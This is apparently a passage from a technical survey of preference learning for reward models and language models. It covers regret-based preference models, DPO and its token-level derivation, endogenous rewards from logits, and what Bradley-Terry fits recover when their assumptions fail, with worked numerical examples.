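*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses a narrower version of bootstrapped return. It argues that people may not know the optimal policy, and assumes only that they can roughly predict what the agent they are watching will do next. The last term of the score is therefore the value of the last step under that agent's policy. If the agent always goes down in B, left is worth 0 and right is worth 1, so a person chooses left with probability 0.269. If the agent always goes up, the probability is 0.731. These answers apply to one policy, and the algorithm collects new ones each time it changes the policy that produces the segments.

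### Comparing log-probabilities

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, train a policy directly from regret answers without first fitting a reward. They use soft advantages, which equal τ log π*(a|s), where π* is now the optimal softmax policy. Substituting this into the regret model gives the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2:

σ(Σ_1 γ^t τ log π*(a_t|s_t) − Σ_2 γ^t τ log π*(a_t|s_t)).

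The formula no longer contains rewards or values. The learner replaces π* with its own policy π and adjusts π to make the observed answers as probable as possible. When a person compares single actions in one state, the resulting loss is the one Khorasani and colleagues later studied.

When γ and τ are both 1, the formula is the ratio form of the Bradley-Terry model, and a segment's strength is the product of its action probabilities. The strength is 0.755 for left in A and 0.881 for up in B, so a person prefers left with probability 0.755/(0.755 + 0.881) = 0.462, as in the table above.

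Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind lead to the optimal policy. The fit must reproduce every difference in score, so at most a constant is left undetermined. That constant must be zero, because adding any other constant to every log-probability would stop the probabilities in a state from summing to one. They also show that the learned policy is optimal for some reward with any amount of data, but this guarantee is weak because the policy is always optimal for the reward given by its own log-probabilities.

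With limited data, many policies can fit equally well. If B had a third action that appeared in no comparison, the answers would fix only the ratio of the probabilities of up and down, and the learner could put nearly all the probability on the third action. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number between 0 and 1. Raising the probabilities of both segments then lowers the loss, which favours actions that appear in the data. The method also requires the person's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be hard to communicate in practice.

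Soft advantages also penalise states with many good options. If a state has ten equally good actions, each has probability 0.1 and a soft advantage of −2.30 at τ = 1. Going up in B has a soft advantage of −0.13, so the model predicts that people prefer it to any of the ten with probability 0.90. With ordinary values, all these actions have a regret of 0, so the model would predict indifference. This difference shrinks as the temperature falls.

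Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, criticise the method for scoring every segment as though an optimal agent had produced it. They define regret as V*(s) − Q^π(s,a), where Q^π is the action value under the policy that produced the segment. Suppose half the segments come from an agent that always goes up in B and half from one that always goes down. With ordinary values, people prefer left to right with probability 0.731 for the first agent and 0.269 for the second. If the analyst pools the answers, left and right look equally good. Cho and colleagues prevent this by recording which policy produced each segment. Their score equals τ log π*(a|s) minus a penalty for how far that policy later departs from the optimal one. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea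 to a language model's reasoning steps, arguing that people judge an unfinished argument by where they expect it to lead.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Developers often fit answers with a model that assumes people compare partial returns, without knowing how people arrived at them. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) work out what happens if people actually compare regret. The model can still fit perfectly, because regret is also a sum over steps, but the number it assigns to each step is an advantage. In the two-state example, these numbers are 0 for left, −1 for right, 0 for up and −2 for down, whereas the true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 0, in the same order.

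An agent trained on the exact advantages as if they were rewards still learns an optimal policy. The best action in each state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent maximises its return by always taking the best action. All future values are then 0, so the discount factor makes no difference. Each mistake earns a negative reward immediately, which can speed up training. Like the log-policy reward, however, the advantages are a shaped version of the true reward, and an agent trained on them can learn the wrong policy if the environment changes.

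A fitted advantage may also be off by a constant, because comparisons of equally long segments don't change when the same number is added to every step. Subtracting 2 from each of the four numbers makes "left, then up" worth −4 and "right" worth −3, so an agent that maximises the total goes right. In tasks where an agent can go round in circles, the constant can give a loop a positive total, and the agent then never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to finish even when it should carry on. Choosing the action with the highest number in each state avoids the problem, since the constant is the same for every action. Another remedy is to include segments that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step.

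Knox and colleagues use this argument to reinterpret the training of chatbots. Developers usually treat each response as a complete episode, even though a conversation may continue for many turns. The argument assumes that people compare responses by regret. The fitted number then already reflects the rest of the conversation, and choosing the response with the highest number is correct for any discount factor.

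Bootstrapped-return answers can do much more harm when a developer fits them as partial returns. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that comparisons of single transitions from the same state then produce the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. Their example has three states. An agent that tries to leave the first state succeeds with a small probability, say 1 in 15, and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move on to a goal state, which gives a reward of 20 and sends it back to the start. An agent that always tries to move on earns an average of 1.12 per step.

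| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

An agent trained on the learned rewards stays in the intermediate state forever, where the learned reward is 16.8 per step but the true reward is −1. Training on the exact advantage would have prevented this, because the advantage is 0 for moving on from the intermediate state and −2.12 for staying.

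Marklund and Van Roy compare the possible mismatches more generally. The next table shows whether a learner that knows the true transition probabilities and receives unlimited answers will learn a reward that ranks policies as the person would.

| What people compare | Fitted as partial return | Fitted as regret | Fitted as bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
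| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

A bootstrapped-return fit can handle partial-return answers by setting V to zero everywhere, and regret answers by also using the advantages as rewards. But if the person comparing regret has wrong beliefs about the world, those advantages describe what would be best in the world as that person imagines it, so in the treasure example the robot would learn to keep walking into the left-hand wall.

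## Language models: prompts as contexts and policies as rewards

Two responses to the same prompt start from the same text, and both are usually complete. This removes some of the doubt about what people are comparing, because neither the starting point nor an unseen continuation can favour one response. But annotators rarely compare responses to different prompts, so each prompt is a separate context whose scores have their own arbitrary zero.

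The reward-model loss introduced earlier is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

Adding a context offset b(x), which can be any function of the prompt, leaves the loss unchanged because it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 3 and 1 to two answers to a maths question, and 2 and 0 to two poems written for another prompt. A second model that gives 3 and 1 to the answers but 52 and 50 to the poems fits every dataset of same-prompt comparisons as well as the first.

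### Prompt offsets

A trained reward model outputs definite numbers, but the offset for each prompt depends on the model's starting weights, its architecture and any penalty on large scores. The comparisons do not directly determine it. A score of 3 for the maths answer and 2 for the poem is therefore no evidence that the maths answer is better. To compare them, a developer needs something more, such as direct comparisons across prompts, or a baseline response to each prompt that the developer is willing to treat as equally good across all prompts. The developer does not need these additions to choose the best of several responses to one prompt.

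In principle, the offset doesn't matter in reinforcement learning either. The policy has no effect on which prompts it gets, so adding b(x) changes every policy's average reward by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. In practice, the offset can make training noisier. REINFORCE, a basic training method, adjusts the policy after each sampled response in proportion to that response's reward. Suppose a policy picks between two responses with equal probability, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the only adjustable number is the difference between the responses' logits (the scores that go into the softmax). The update is then 0.5 after the better response and 0 after the worse one, or 0.25 on average. With an offset of 100, the updates are 50.5 and −50. The average is still 0.25, but each update is about 200 times that size.

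Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the offset exactly, because it samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each reward. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of GRPO that does this to train writing models. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which the offset doesn't affect. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward from each state. The critic has to learn the offsets from experience, and its errors remain as noise. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) avoids a critic for a similar reason. Its reward contains a term that depends only on the state, which does no harm in REINFORCE but makes the critic's targets harder to fit.

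Other uses depend on the offset. A developer who keeps only training examples that score above 10 will keep both poems if they score 52 and 50, but neither if they score 2 and 0. The offset can also matter in conversations, because an early response affects the later context. Suppose an assistant can ask a clarifying question, which scores 1, or answer at once, which scores 0 and ends the conversation. After the question, a good follow-up scores 2 and a bad one scores 0. Scores of −3 and −5 for the follow-ups would fit the same comparisons. An assistant that maximises its total score over the conversation will ask the question with the first pair of follow-up scores, for a total of 3. With the second pair it will answer at once, because asking would give a total of −2 at best.

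For a single response, a prompt offset b(x) is a case of potential shaping, with Φ(x) = −b(x). Over several turns it generally isn't, because potential shaping would also require subtracting the later prompt's offset from the reward for the response that led to that prompt.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, relies on the offset cancelling. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, restate its derivation before extending it to single tokens. It starts from the usual objective of training on a reward model, which is a high reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the language model as it was before this stage. For one prompt, the policy maximises

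Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Splitting the logarithm turns the objective into

Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x)] − β Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x).

This is the single-state problem with an entropy bonus, with β as the temperature and the bracket in place of the action value. Its solution is a softmax policy:

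π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and the last term depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula it cancels, which leaves

P(chosen over rejected) = σ(β log[π*(y_chosen|x)/π_ref(y_chosen|x)] − β log[π*(y_rejected|x)/π_ref(y_rejected|x)]).

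DPO puts the model it is training in place of π* and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. It needs no separate reward model because it uses β log(π/π_ref), which researchers call the implicit reward, as the reward.

Suppose that training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.1. The logarithms of the two ratios differ by ln 4 = 1.386, so the modelled preference is σ(0.1 × 1.386) = 0.535, slightly better than even. For a preference of 0.731, the first ratio would have to be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the second, instead of 4 times. Small changes to each token (a word or piece of a word) can produce this difference. If both responses have 100 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the chosen response by 5 per cent and lower that of each token in the rejected response by 5 per cent.

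The modelled preference depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other. If the chosen response falls to a quarter of its former probability and the rejected one to a sixteenth, the preference is again 0.535. Developers see the probability of chosen responses fall during DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues explain why they should expect this. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's own responses is never positive. For example, if two responses start at 0.5 each and move to 0.8 and 0.2, their log-probabilities change by 0.47 and −0.92, an average of −0.22. Developers often first train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, so these resemble its typical output and lose probability on average.

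Rafailov and colleagues checked this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model that summarised Reddit posts. After an imitation stage, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both declined, while the gap between them grew. Without that stage, the implicit rewards of chosen summaries stayed above zero. When both responses in the data lose probability, other responses must gain it, including ones no annotator has seen.

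Implicit rewards are no more comparable across prompts than other scores. If β is 1 and the reference model gives two responses equal probability, true rewards of 2 and 1 produce implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62. True rewards of 12 and 11 on another prompt produce the same implicit rewards.

### One token at a time

The derivation treats a whole response as one action, although a language model writes one token after another. In the token-level version, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition simply appends it. There is no chance in the transitions and no discounting. With the penalty applied at every token, the soft Bellman equation is

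Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′),

and the optimal policy satisfies β log π*(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Together they give

β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, as they did for paths, leaving the total reward minus V(x), the soft value of the prompt. V(x) equals β log Z(x), and it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Rafailov and colleagues therefore derive the DPO loss again, this time for a reward that can arrive at any token.

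A language model produces a logit for every possible next token and applies a softmax to them. Its logits therefore have the form of soft action values, and Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. This is true of any softmax policy, even one that writes nonsense. DPO connects the reward to people's preferences by adjusting the logits until the corresponding reward agrees with their comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this way of writing the reward can represent any pattern of preferences that a token-level reward could produce, as long as the responses start from the same prompt and run to their end.

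The score of a single token, like the log-policy reward, is an advantage. Unlike the total, it includes the value of the text the token makes possible, so it can rank two tokens in the opposite order to their true rewards.

An advantage may be what a developer wants for locating mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit reward changed mainly at the altered tokens, although the model had learned only from judgments of whole summaries. They presented this as a qualitative illustration and did not measure how often it works.

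By the same algebra, searching for the text with the highest total of reward, reference penalty and remaining value is equivalent to searching for the most probable text under the DPO model. In a test on 256 prompts, keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against people's preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five produced very long summaries and lower win rates. Rafailov and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

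The token-level view also shows when it matters whether annotators judge by partial return or by regret. Knox and colleagues show that the two models give identical probabilities if transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and finish at the end of the task. The regret of a complete response is then the value of the prompt minus the response's total reward, and the value of the prompt cancels when two responses are compared. Two complete answers to a one-off question meet these conditions, so DPO follows from either assumption, and a developer could not determine which one is true from any number of such comparisons.

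In a conversation, the user replies, so neither condition about what follows a response has to hold. An annotator who compares rewards might prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, while one who compares regret might prefer the question because of what it leads to later. Knox and colleagues distinguish choosing a response at each turn from generating that response token by token, during which the user does nothing. The code for generating tokens can stay the same whether annotators are assumed to compare rewards or regret.

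### Rewards from the logits of ordinary models

If logits are soft action values, it should be possible to read a reward from a language model that has never seen a comparison. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, do this and call the result the endogenous reward. They treat the training text as a record of an expert choosing tokens. Next-token prediction fits a softmax policy to that record by maximum likelihood, which is also what a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning does, so the logits solve both problems. Inverting the soft Bellman equation at temperature α gives

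r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − V̂(s′) = α log π̂(a|s) + V̂(s) − V̂(s′),

where the hats mark quantities that come from the model's logits. Over a whole response, the sum is

α log π̂(y|x) + V̂(x).

V̂(x) is another prompt offset, so the endogenous reward ranks two responses to the same prompt by their probability under the model. The token-level rewards contain more information than this ranking, but the training text determines them only up to potential shaping, because adding the same constant to every logit in one context changes neither the model's predictions nor its loss.

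*LC-ERD* (2026) claims to remove this ambiguity by selecting the reward with the smallest norm. Like the least-squares rule of Belomestny and colleagues, this method picks one reward from the set without providing evidence that it is the true one. The mathematical link is sound and quite general. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) establishes a one-to-one correspondence between next-token models and models that score whole texts, and shows that it is a special case of the soft Bellman equation. This correspondence does not establish whether a text's score measures its quality.

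The answer depends on who wrote the training text and why. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists as one assumption that the text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. Li, Xu and colleagues themselves note that responses that occur often in the training data get higher rewards. If the text comes from the internet, a common misconception therefore gets a higher reward than a rare correction.

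Although the true reward cannot be recovered, the error in the predicted preferences can be bounded. If the expert follows a softmax policy with soft values, the endogenous reward gives the probability of preferring one response to another with an error of at most αHε/2. Here H is the length of the response, and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. With α = 1 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.002, since no probability can be wrong by more than 1. A model's largest error over all contexts, including rare ones, is unlikely to be that small.

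The experiments are therefore more informative than the bound, though Li, Xu and colleagues describe them as initial results. They compared the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reward models trained on preference data, using RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The table shows the percentage of correct rankings for the endogenous reward and for the best of the trained models.

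| Reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |

The overall scores tie because a large lead in chat offsets lower scores in the other three subjects. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of next-token prediction, because Qwen's developers had already trained the Instruct model on preferences. The results also depended heavily on the system prompt. The endogenous reward agreed with 76.9 per cent of academic preferences in another dataset when the prompt was for academic work, but with only 30.4 per cent when it was for entertainment.

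### Training on a model's own probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues also trained a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. Its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. Their supporting theorem gives an upper bound on how far the model's reward falls short of the expert's. The bound grows with the square of the response length before such training, but only in proportion to the length after it. Because these are only upper bounds, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained model is better.

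A model can improve by training on its endogenous reward, even though that reward comes only from the model itself. Without an entropy bonus, the policy that maximises this reward always produces the original model's most probable response. How much this helps depends on why the training text varies. If it varies because writers sometimes make mistakes, as is plausible in arithmetic, choosing the most probable response removes many of those mistakes. For a story, which can be written well in many ways, it removes the variety.

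Wang and colleagues met the second problem when they rewarded writing models with the log-probabilities of a copy trained on good writing. For any context, the best policy under this reward puts all its probability on a single token. In practice the text became more formulaic, a failure they call triviality bias. Their correction adds a term proportional to

(1 − π_s)^λ log(π_s/π_b),

where π_b and π_s are the probabilities of a token before and after the training on good writing, and λ is a positive constant. The logarithm rewards tokens that this training made more likely, and the factor in front shrinks the bonus for tokens that are already nearly certain.

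The next table gives their scores for models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, except in the maths column, which is an average over six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Other language models judged the writing.

| Training | Long-form writing | Literature and arts | Story continuation and similar | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 83.1 | 63.1 | 85.8 | 44.1 |
| Plus log-probability reward | 84.5 | 64.6 | 84.7 | 48.9 |
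| Plus corrected reward | 86.3 | 67.8 | 86.4 | 50.2 |

The uncorrected reward improved results in three of the four columns, most of all in maths, and slightly worsened them in the fourth. So a model's own probabilities contain useful information, but maximising them is a poor goal for open-ended writing.

A policy trained on the raw sum of log-probabilities also favours short responses, because log-probabilities are never positive and every extra token lowers the total. Wang and colleagues divide the sum by the response's length. If the reward included V̂(x), this division would bring the prompt offset back, because the offset's contribution would depend on length. A value of 100 would add 1 to the per-token average of a 100-token response but only 0.5 to that of a 200-token one.

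Li, Vu and colleagues instead subtract, from the model's log-probability for each token, the log-probability that the same model gave the token halfway through its training on demonstrations. The difference has the form of DPO's implicit reward with β = 1 and the halfway model as the reference, and it measures what the model learned in the second half of training. In one example, they altered a correct solution so that it multiplied an hourly wage by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. Training on this reward improved four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following tests, using only the prompts from the imitation stage.

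### Implicit and explicit reward models

A developer with preference data can fit an implicit reward with DPO or an explicit one, usually by adding a layer to the language model that outputs a score. Both would recover the same reward differences between responses given unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, but they generalise differently when data is limited. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, using the same data and Bradley-Terry loss.

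Their explanation is easiest to see for responses of a single token. The model has a vector u_y for each token y, and the token's logit is the product of u_y with a vector h(x) that represents the prompt. The difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected tokens is

(u_chosen − u_rejected) · h(x).

If training adjusts only the token vectors, comparing "yes" with "no" changes only the vectors of those two words. The model learns nothing about "certainly" and "never", and Razin and colleagues prove that its accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly one half. An explicit reward model multiplies a shared vector by a representation of the prompt and response together. When training adjusts this vector to favour "yes", the score of "certainly" also rises if the two have similar representations.

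In longer responses, the implicit reward of a paraphrase can even move in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time because they had learned to prefer particular wordings.

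Larger tests used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of pairs they ranked correctly after training on either general chat data or maths data. "New wording" means paraphrases and translations for the chat data, and a different set of maths problems for the maths data.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
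| Chat | New wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | New wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The explicit models performed better on new wording in both cases, as the theory predicts. Their advantage on ordinary chat data is also consistent with the theory, since new chat responses express familiar kinds of content in different words.

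An earlier explanation held that an implicit reward model has a harder task than an explicit one, because the same network must also be able to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit models picked the valid route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit ones, yet never produced a valid route themselves. This is possible because a model can score every valid response higher than every invalid one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of valid responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). That probability can therefore stay near zero if it starts there.

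Razin and colleagues also report that explicit models separate the two responses in a pair by a wider margin, which earlier theory links to faster reinforcement learning. They divide the margin by the standard deviation of the model's rewards over each test set, to allow for differences in scale. But that standard deviation includes variation in the prompt offsets, so a model whose offsets vary more will seem to have narrower margins even if it expresses exactly the same preferences. The accuracies don't have this weakness, because they count comparisons within a prompt.

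The implicit models did better when trained on chat data and tested on maths and code, by 0.720 to 0.621. The explanation based on wording doesn't predict this reversal, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause open. When the models were trained on maths and tested on chat and code, neither kind did much better than guessing.

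## What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when its assumptions fail

The derivations so far assumed that every response has one score and that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A fit returns scores even when these assumptions are false. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what the scores mean in that case, starting from the dataset and assuming nothing about how anyone produced it.

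### The preferences in a dataset

For a given prompt, let P(y, y′) be the share of records in which y is the chosen response and y′ the rejected one. When the two meet, y wins with probability

ω(y over y′) = P(y, y′) / (P(y, y′) + P(y′, y)).

Pukdee and colleagues call these probabilities the conditional preference distribution. The Bradley-Terry model can represent them if and only if each response has a positive number h(y) such that, for every compared pair,

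P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′).

The score is then log h(y). This is Good's condition from the first section, that odds multiply along a chain. If the recorded odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, the odds for A over C must be 6 to 1. If they are 4 to 1, no scores fit all three pairs.

One way of producing data always meets the condition. Suppose that each winner comes from a distribution p₊ and each loser, independently, from a distribution p₋. Then P(y, y′) = p₊(y) p₋(y′), and the score is

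r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)),

up to the usual prompt offset. If response A makes up 60 per cent of winners and 20 per cent of losers, its score is log 3, or 1.10. If B makes up 30 per cent of both, its score is 0. A beats B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 per cent of the records and loses to B in 6 per cent, so it wins three times in four, as the scores predict.

Data can follow the Bradley-Terry model even when the winner and loser of each comparison aren't independent. In ordinary annotation, a judge picks one of two responses, so whether a response wins depends on what it is compared with. Suppose three responses have scores of 1, 0 and −1, and each pair meets equally often. The best response wins 80.6 per cent of its comparisons, so the formula with p₊ and p₋ gives it a score of 1.42, the log of its wins over its losses. The Bradley-Terry fit gives it the correct score of 1.

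### Scores that identify the writer

A developer can make winners and losers independent by taking all the winners from a "good" generator and all the losers from a "bad" one. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, derived the same score for such data from Bayes' rule. Given two texts in random order, one from each generator, the probability that y is the good generator's text is

p₊(y) p₋(y′) / (p₊(y) p₋(y′) + p₊(y′) p₋(y)),

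which equals σ of the difference between the two log-ratios. The score therefore measures how strongly a text points to one generator over the other. Quality affects it only as far as the generators differ in quality, and any other difference between them counts in the same way.

Suppose the good generator answers correctly 90 per cent of the time and opens with "Certainly" 80 per cent of the time. For the bad generator, the figures are 60 and 10 per cent. Within each generator, the opening is unrelated to correctness.

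| Response | Share of winners | Share of losers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with "Certainly" | 0.72 | 0.06 | 2.48 |
| Wrong, with "Certainly" | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Correct, without it | 0.18 | 0.54 | −1.10 |
| Wrong, without it | 0.02 | 0.36 | −2.89 |

The model predicts that a wrong answer with "Certainly" beats a correct one without it 86 per cent of the time. This prediction accurately describes the data, so collecting more of the same data won't change it.

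Training on such a score can exaggerate the differences between the generators. If the bad generator is the reference model, Stephan and colleagues show that the best policy under a reference penalty of strength β is proportional to

p₋(y) (p₊(y)/p₋(y))^(1/β).

At β = 1 this is the good generator. At β = 0.5, the policy in the example is correct 98 per cent of the time and says "Certainly" 99 per cent of the time. In their own training they set β to 0.1, which amplifies differences much more. In their simulation with 100 possible actions and 100 million pairs, the fitted scores matched the formula.

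Their actual data don't quite meet the assumption, because the winner in each pair depends on the loser. The method starts from a sentence of feedback, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. The language model's original email becomes the loser, and the same model's revision of that email becomes the winner. Pukdee and colleagues say this kind of editing is a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit a dataset. If each draft is compared only with its own revision, there is also no chain of comparisons between different drafts, so their relative scores depend entirely on the function that the reward model uses for all of them.

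### The closest Bradley-Terry model

When no scores can reproduce the preferences, the fit is a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

Σ over pairs (share of comparisons between y and y′) × KL(ω(y over y′), σ(r(y) − r(y′))),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities of the two possible answers. With unlimited data and a flexible enough function, the fit is the closest Bradley-Terry model, and pairs that meet more often count for more.

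Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75 per cent of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the fit gives all three options the same score and predicts even odds for every pair. If A and C are compared only a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the scores for A, B and C are 0.81, 0 and −0.81. The model then predicts that A beats C 83 per cent of the time, although C wins 75 per cent of those comparisons. The preferences are the same in both datasets, and the scores differ only because of how often the developer compared each pair.

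This happens in the even case because a fit with a separate score for each option depends only on how many comparisons each option wins, and a balanced cycle gives every option as many extra wins as extra losses. Pukdee and colleagues used this fact in a simulation with 16 responses to each prompt. They started from preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry model and added cycles among groups of three responses without changing any response's total wins. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the scores was 0.10 for the original preferences and 0.07 for the cyclic ones, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 0.028 for the original preferences and 0.066 for the cyclic ones. Stable scores are therefore no evidence that the model holds, and a developer has to compare predicted and observed probabilities for individual pairs to check it.

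### Margin and connectivity

With limited data, even a correct model can put responses in the wrong order. The margin of a pair is the true difference between the two responses' scores. A fit orders the pair correctly if its error in estimating that difference is smaller than the margin, so pairs with large margins are easier to order.

The size of the error depends partly on connectivity, which is defined using a ratio for any two candidate score functions. The numerator is the mean squared difference between the score gaps they predict on the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the functions over the responses on which the developer will use them. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. When it is close to zero, some two functions predict almost the same score gaps on the training data but different gaps among the responses on which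 they will be used. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error that is inversely proportional to connectivity.

When three options have separate scores and are equally important in use, connectivity is 3 if every pair is compared equally often, and 1.5 if half the comparisons are between A and B and half between B and C. It falls to 0.09 if 98 per cent are between A and B and the rest between B and C, because so few comparisons involve C.

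The simulations mostly agreed with the theory. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, made them easier to learn, especially from few comparisons. Another test compared ways of picking the losers. Connectivity was 3.3 when all responses were equally likely to be picked, 0.03 when the selection strongly favoured bad responses and 0.006 when it strongly favoured good ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but could still be poor when it was high. Picking losers to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

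They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They then tested how well these models agreed with a stronger reward model's labels on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
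| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that both quantities matter, since SHP has the highest connectivity and UltraFeedback the largest margins. Four datasets are weak support for this. UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The measurements also look unreliable. For this test, the researchers replaced the variance in the definition with the mean squared difference between the score gaps on the test pairs. This version of connectivity equals 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback was only 0.0009, possibly because 10,000 pairs are too few for a model with thousands of features.

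### Annotators who disagree

Most datasets pool the answers of many people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states that the model then assumes each response has one true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases for two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. These assumptions don't hold for a population that splits into camps over some questions.

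Suppose 70 per cent of annotators favour one response over another by 1 point, and 30 per cent oppose it by 4. The mean difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. If each person answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the first response wins with probability

0.7 σ(1) + 0.3 σ(−4) = 0.517.

The fitted difference is therefore +0.07, even though the mean is negative. The strength of the minority's opposition hardly matters, because σ is already close to zero at −4. Even at −40, the pooled probability would fall only to 0.512.

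The mean depends on treating the two groups' points as equal, and we can't tell from the answers whether they are, because each group may have its own temperature. A developer who wants to maximise average satisfaction needs information from outside the comparisons to determine this.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the date or the criterion a group of annotators used. They prove that if every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another option. This is because the fit makes each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual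 wins.

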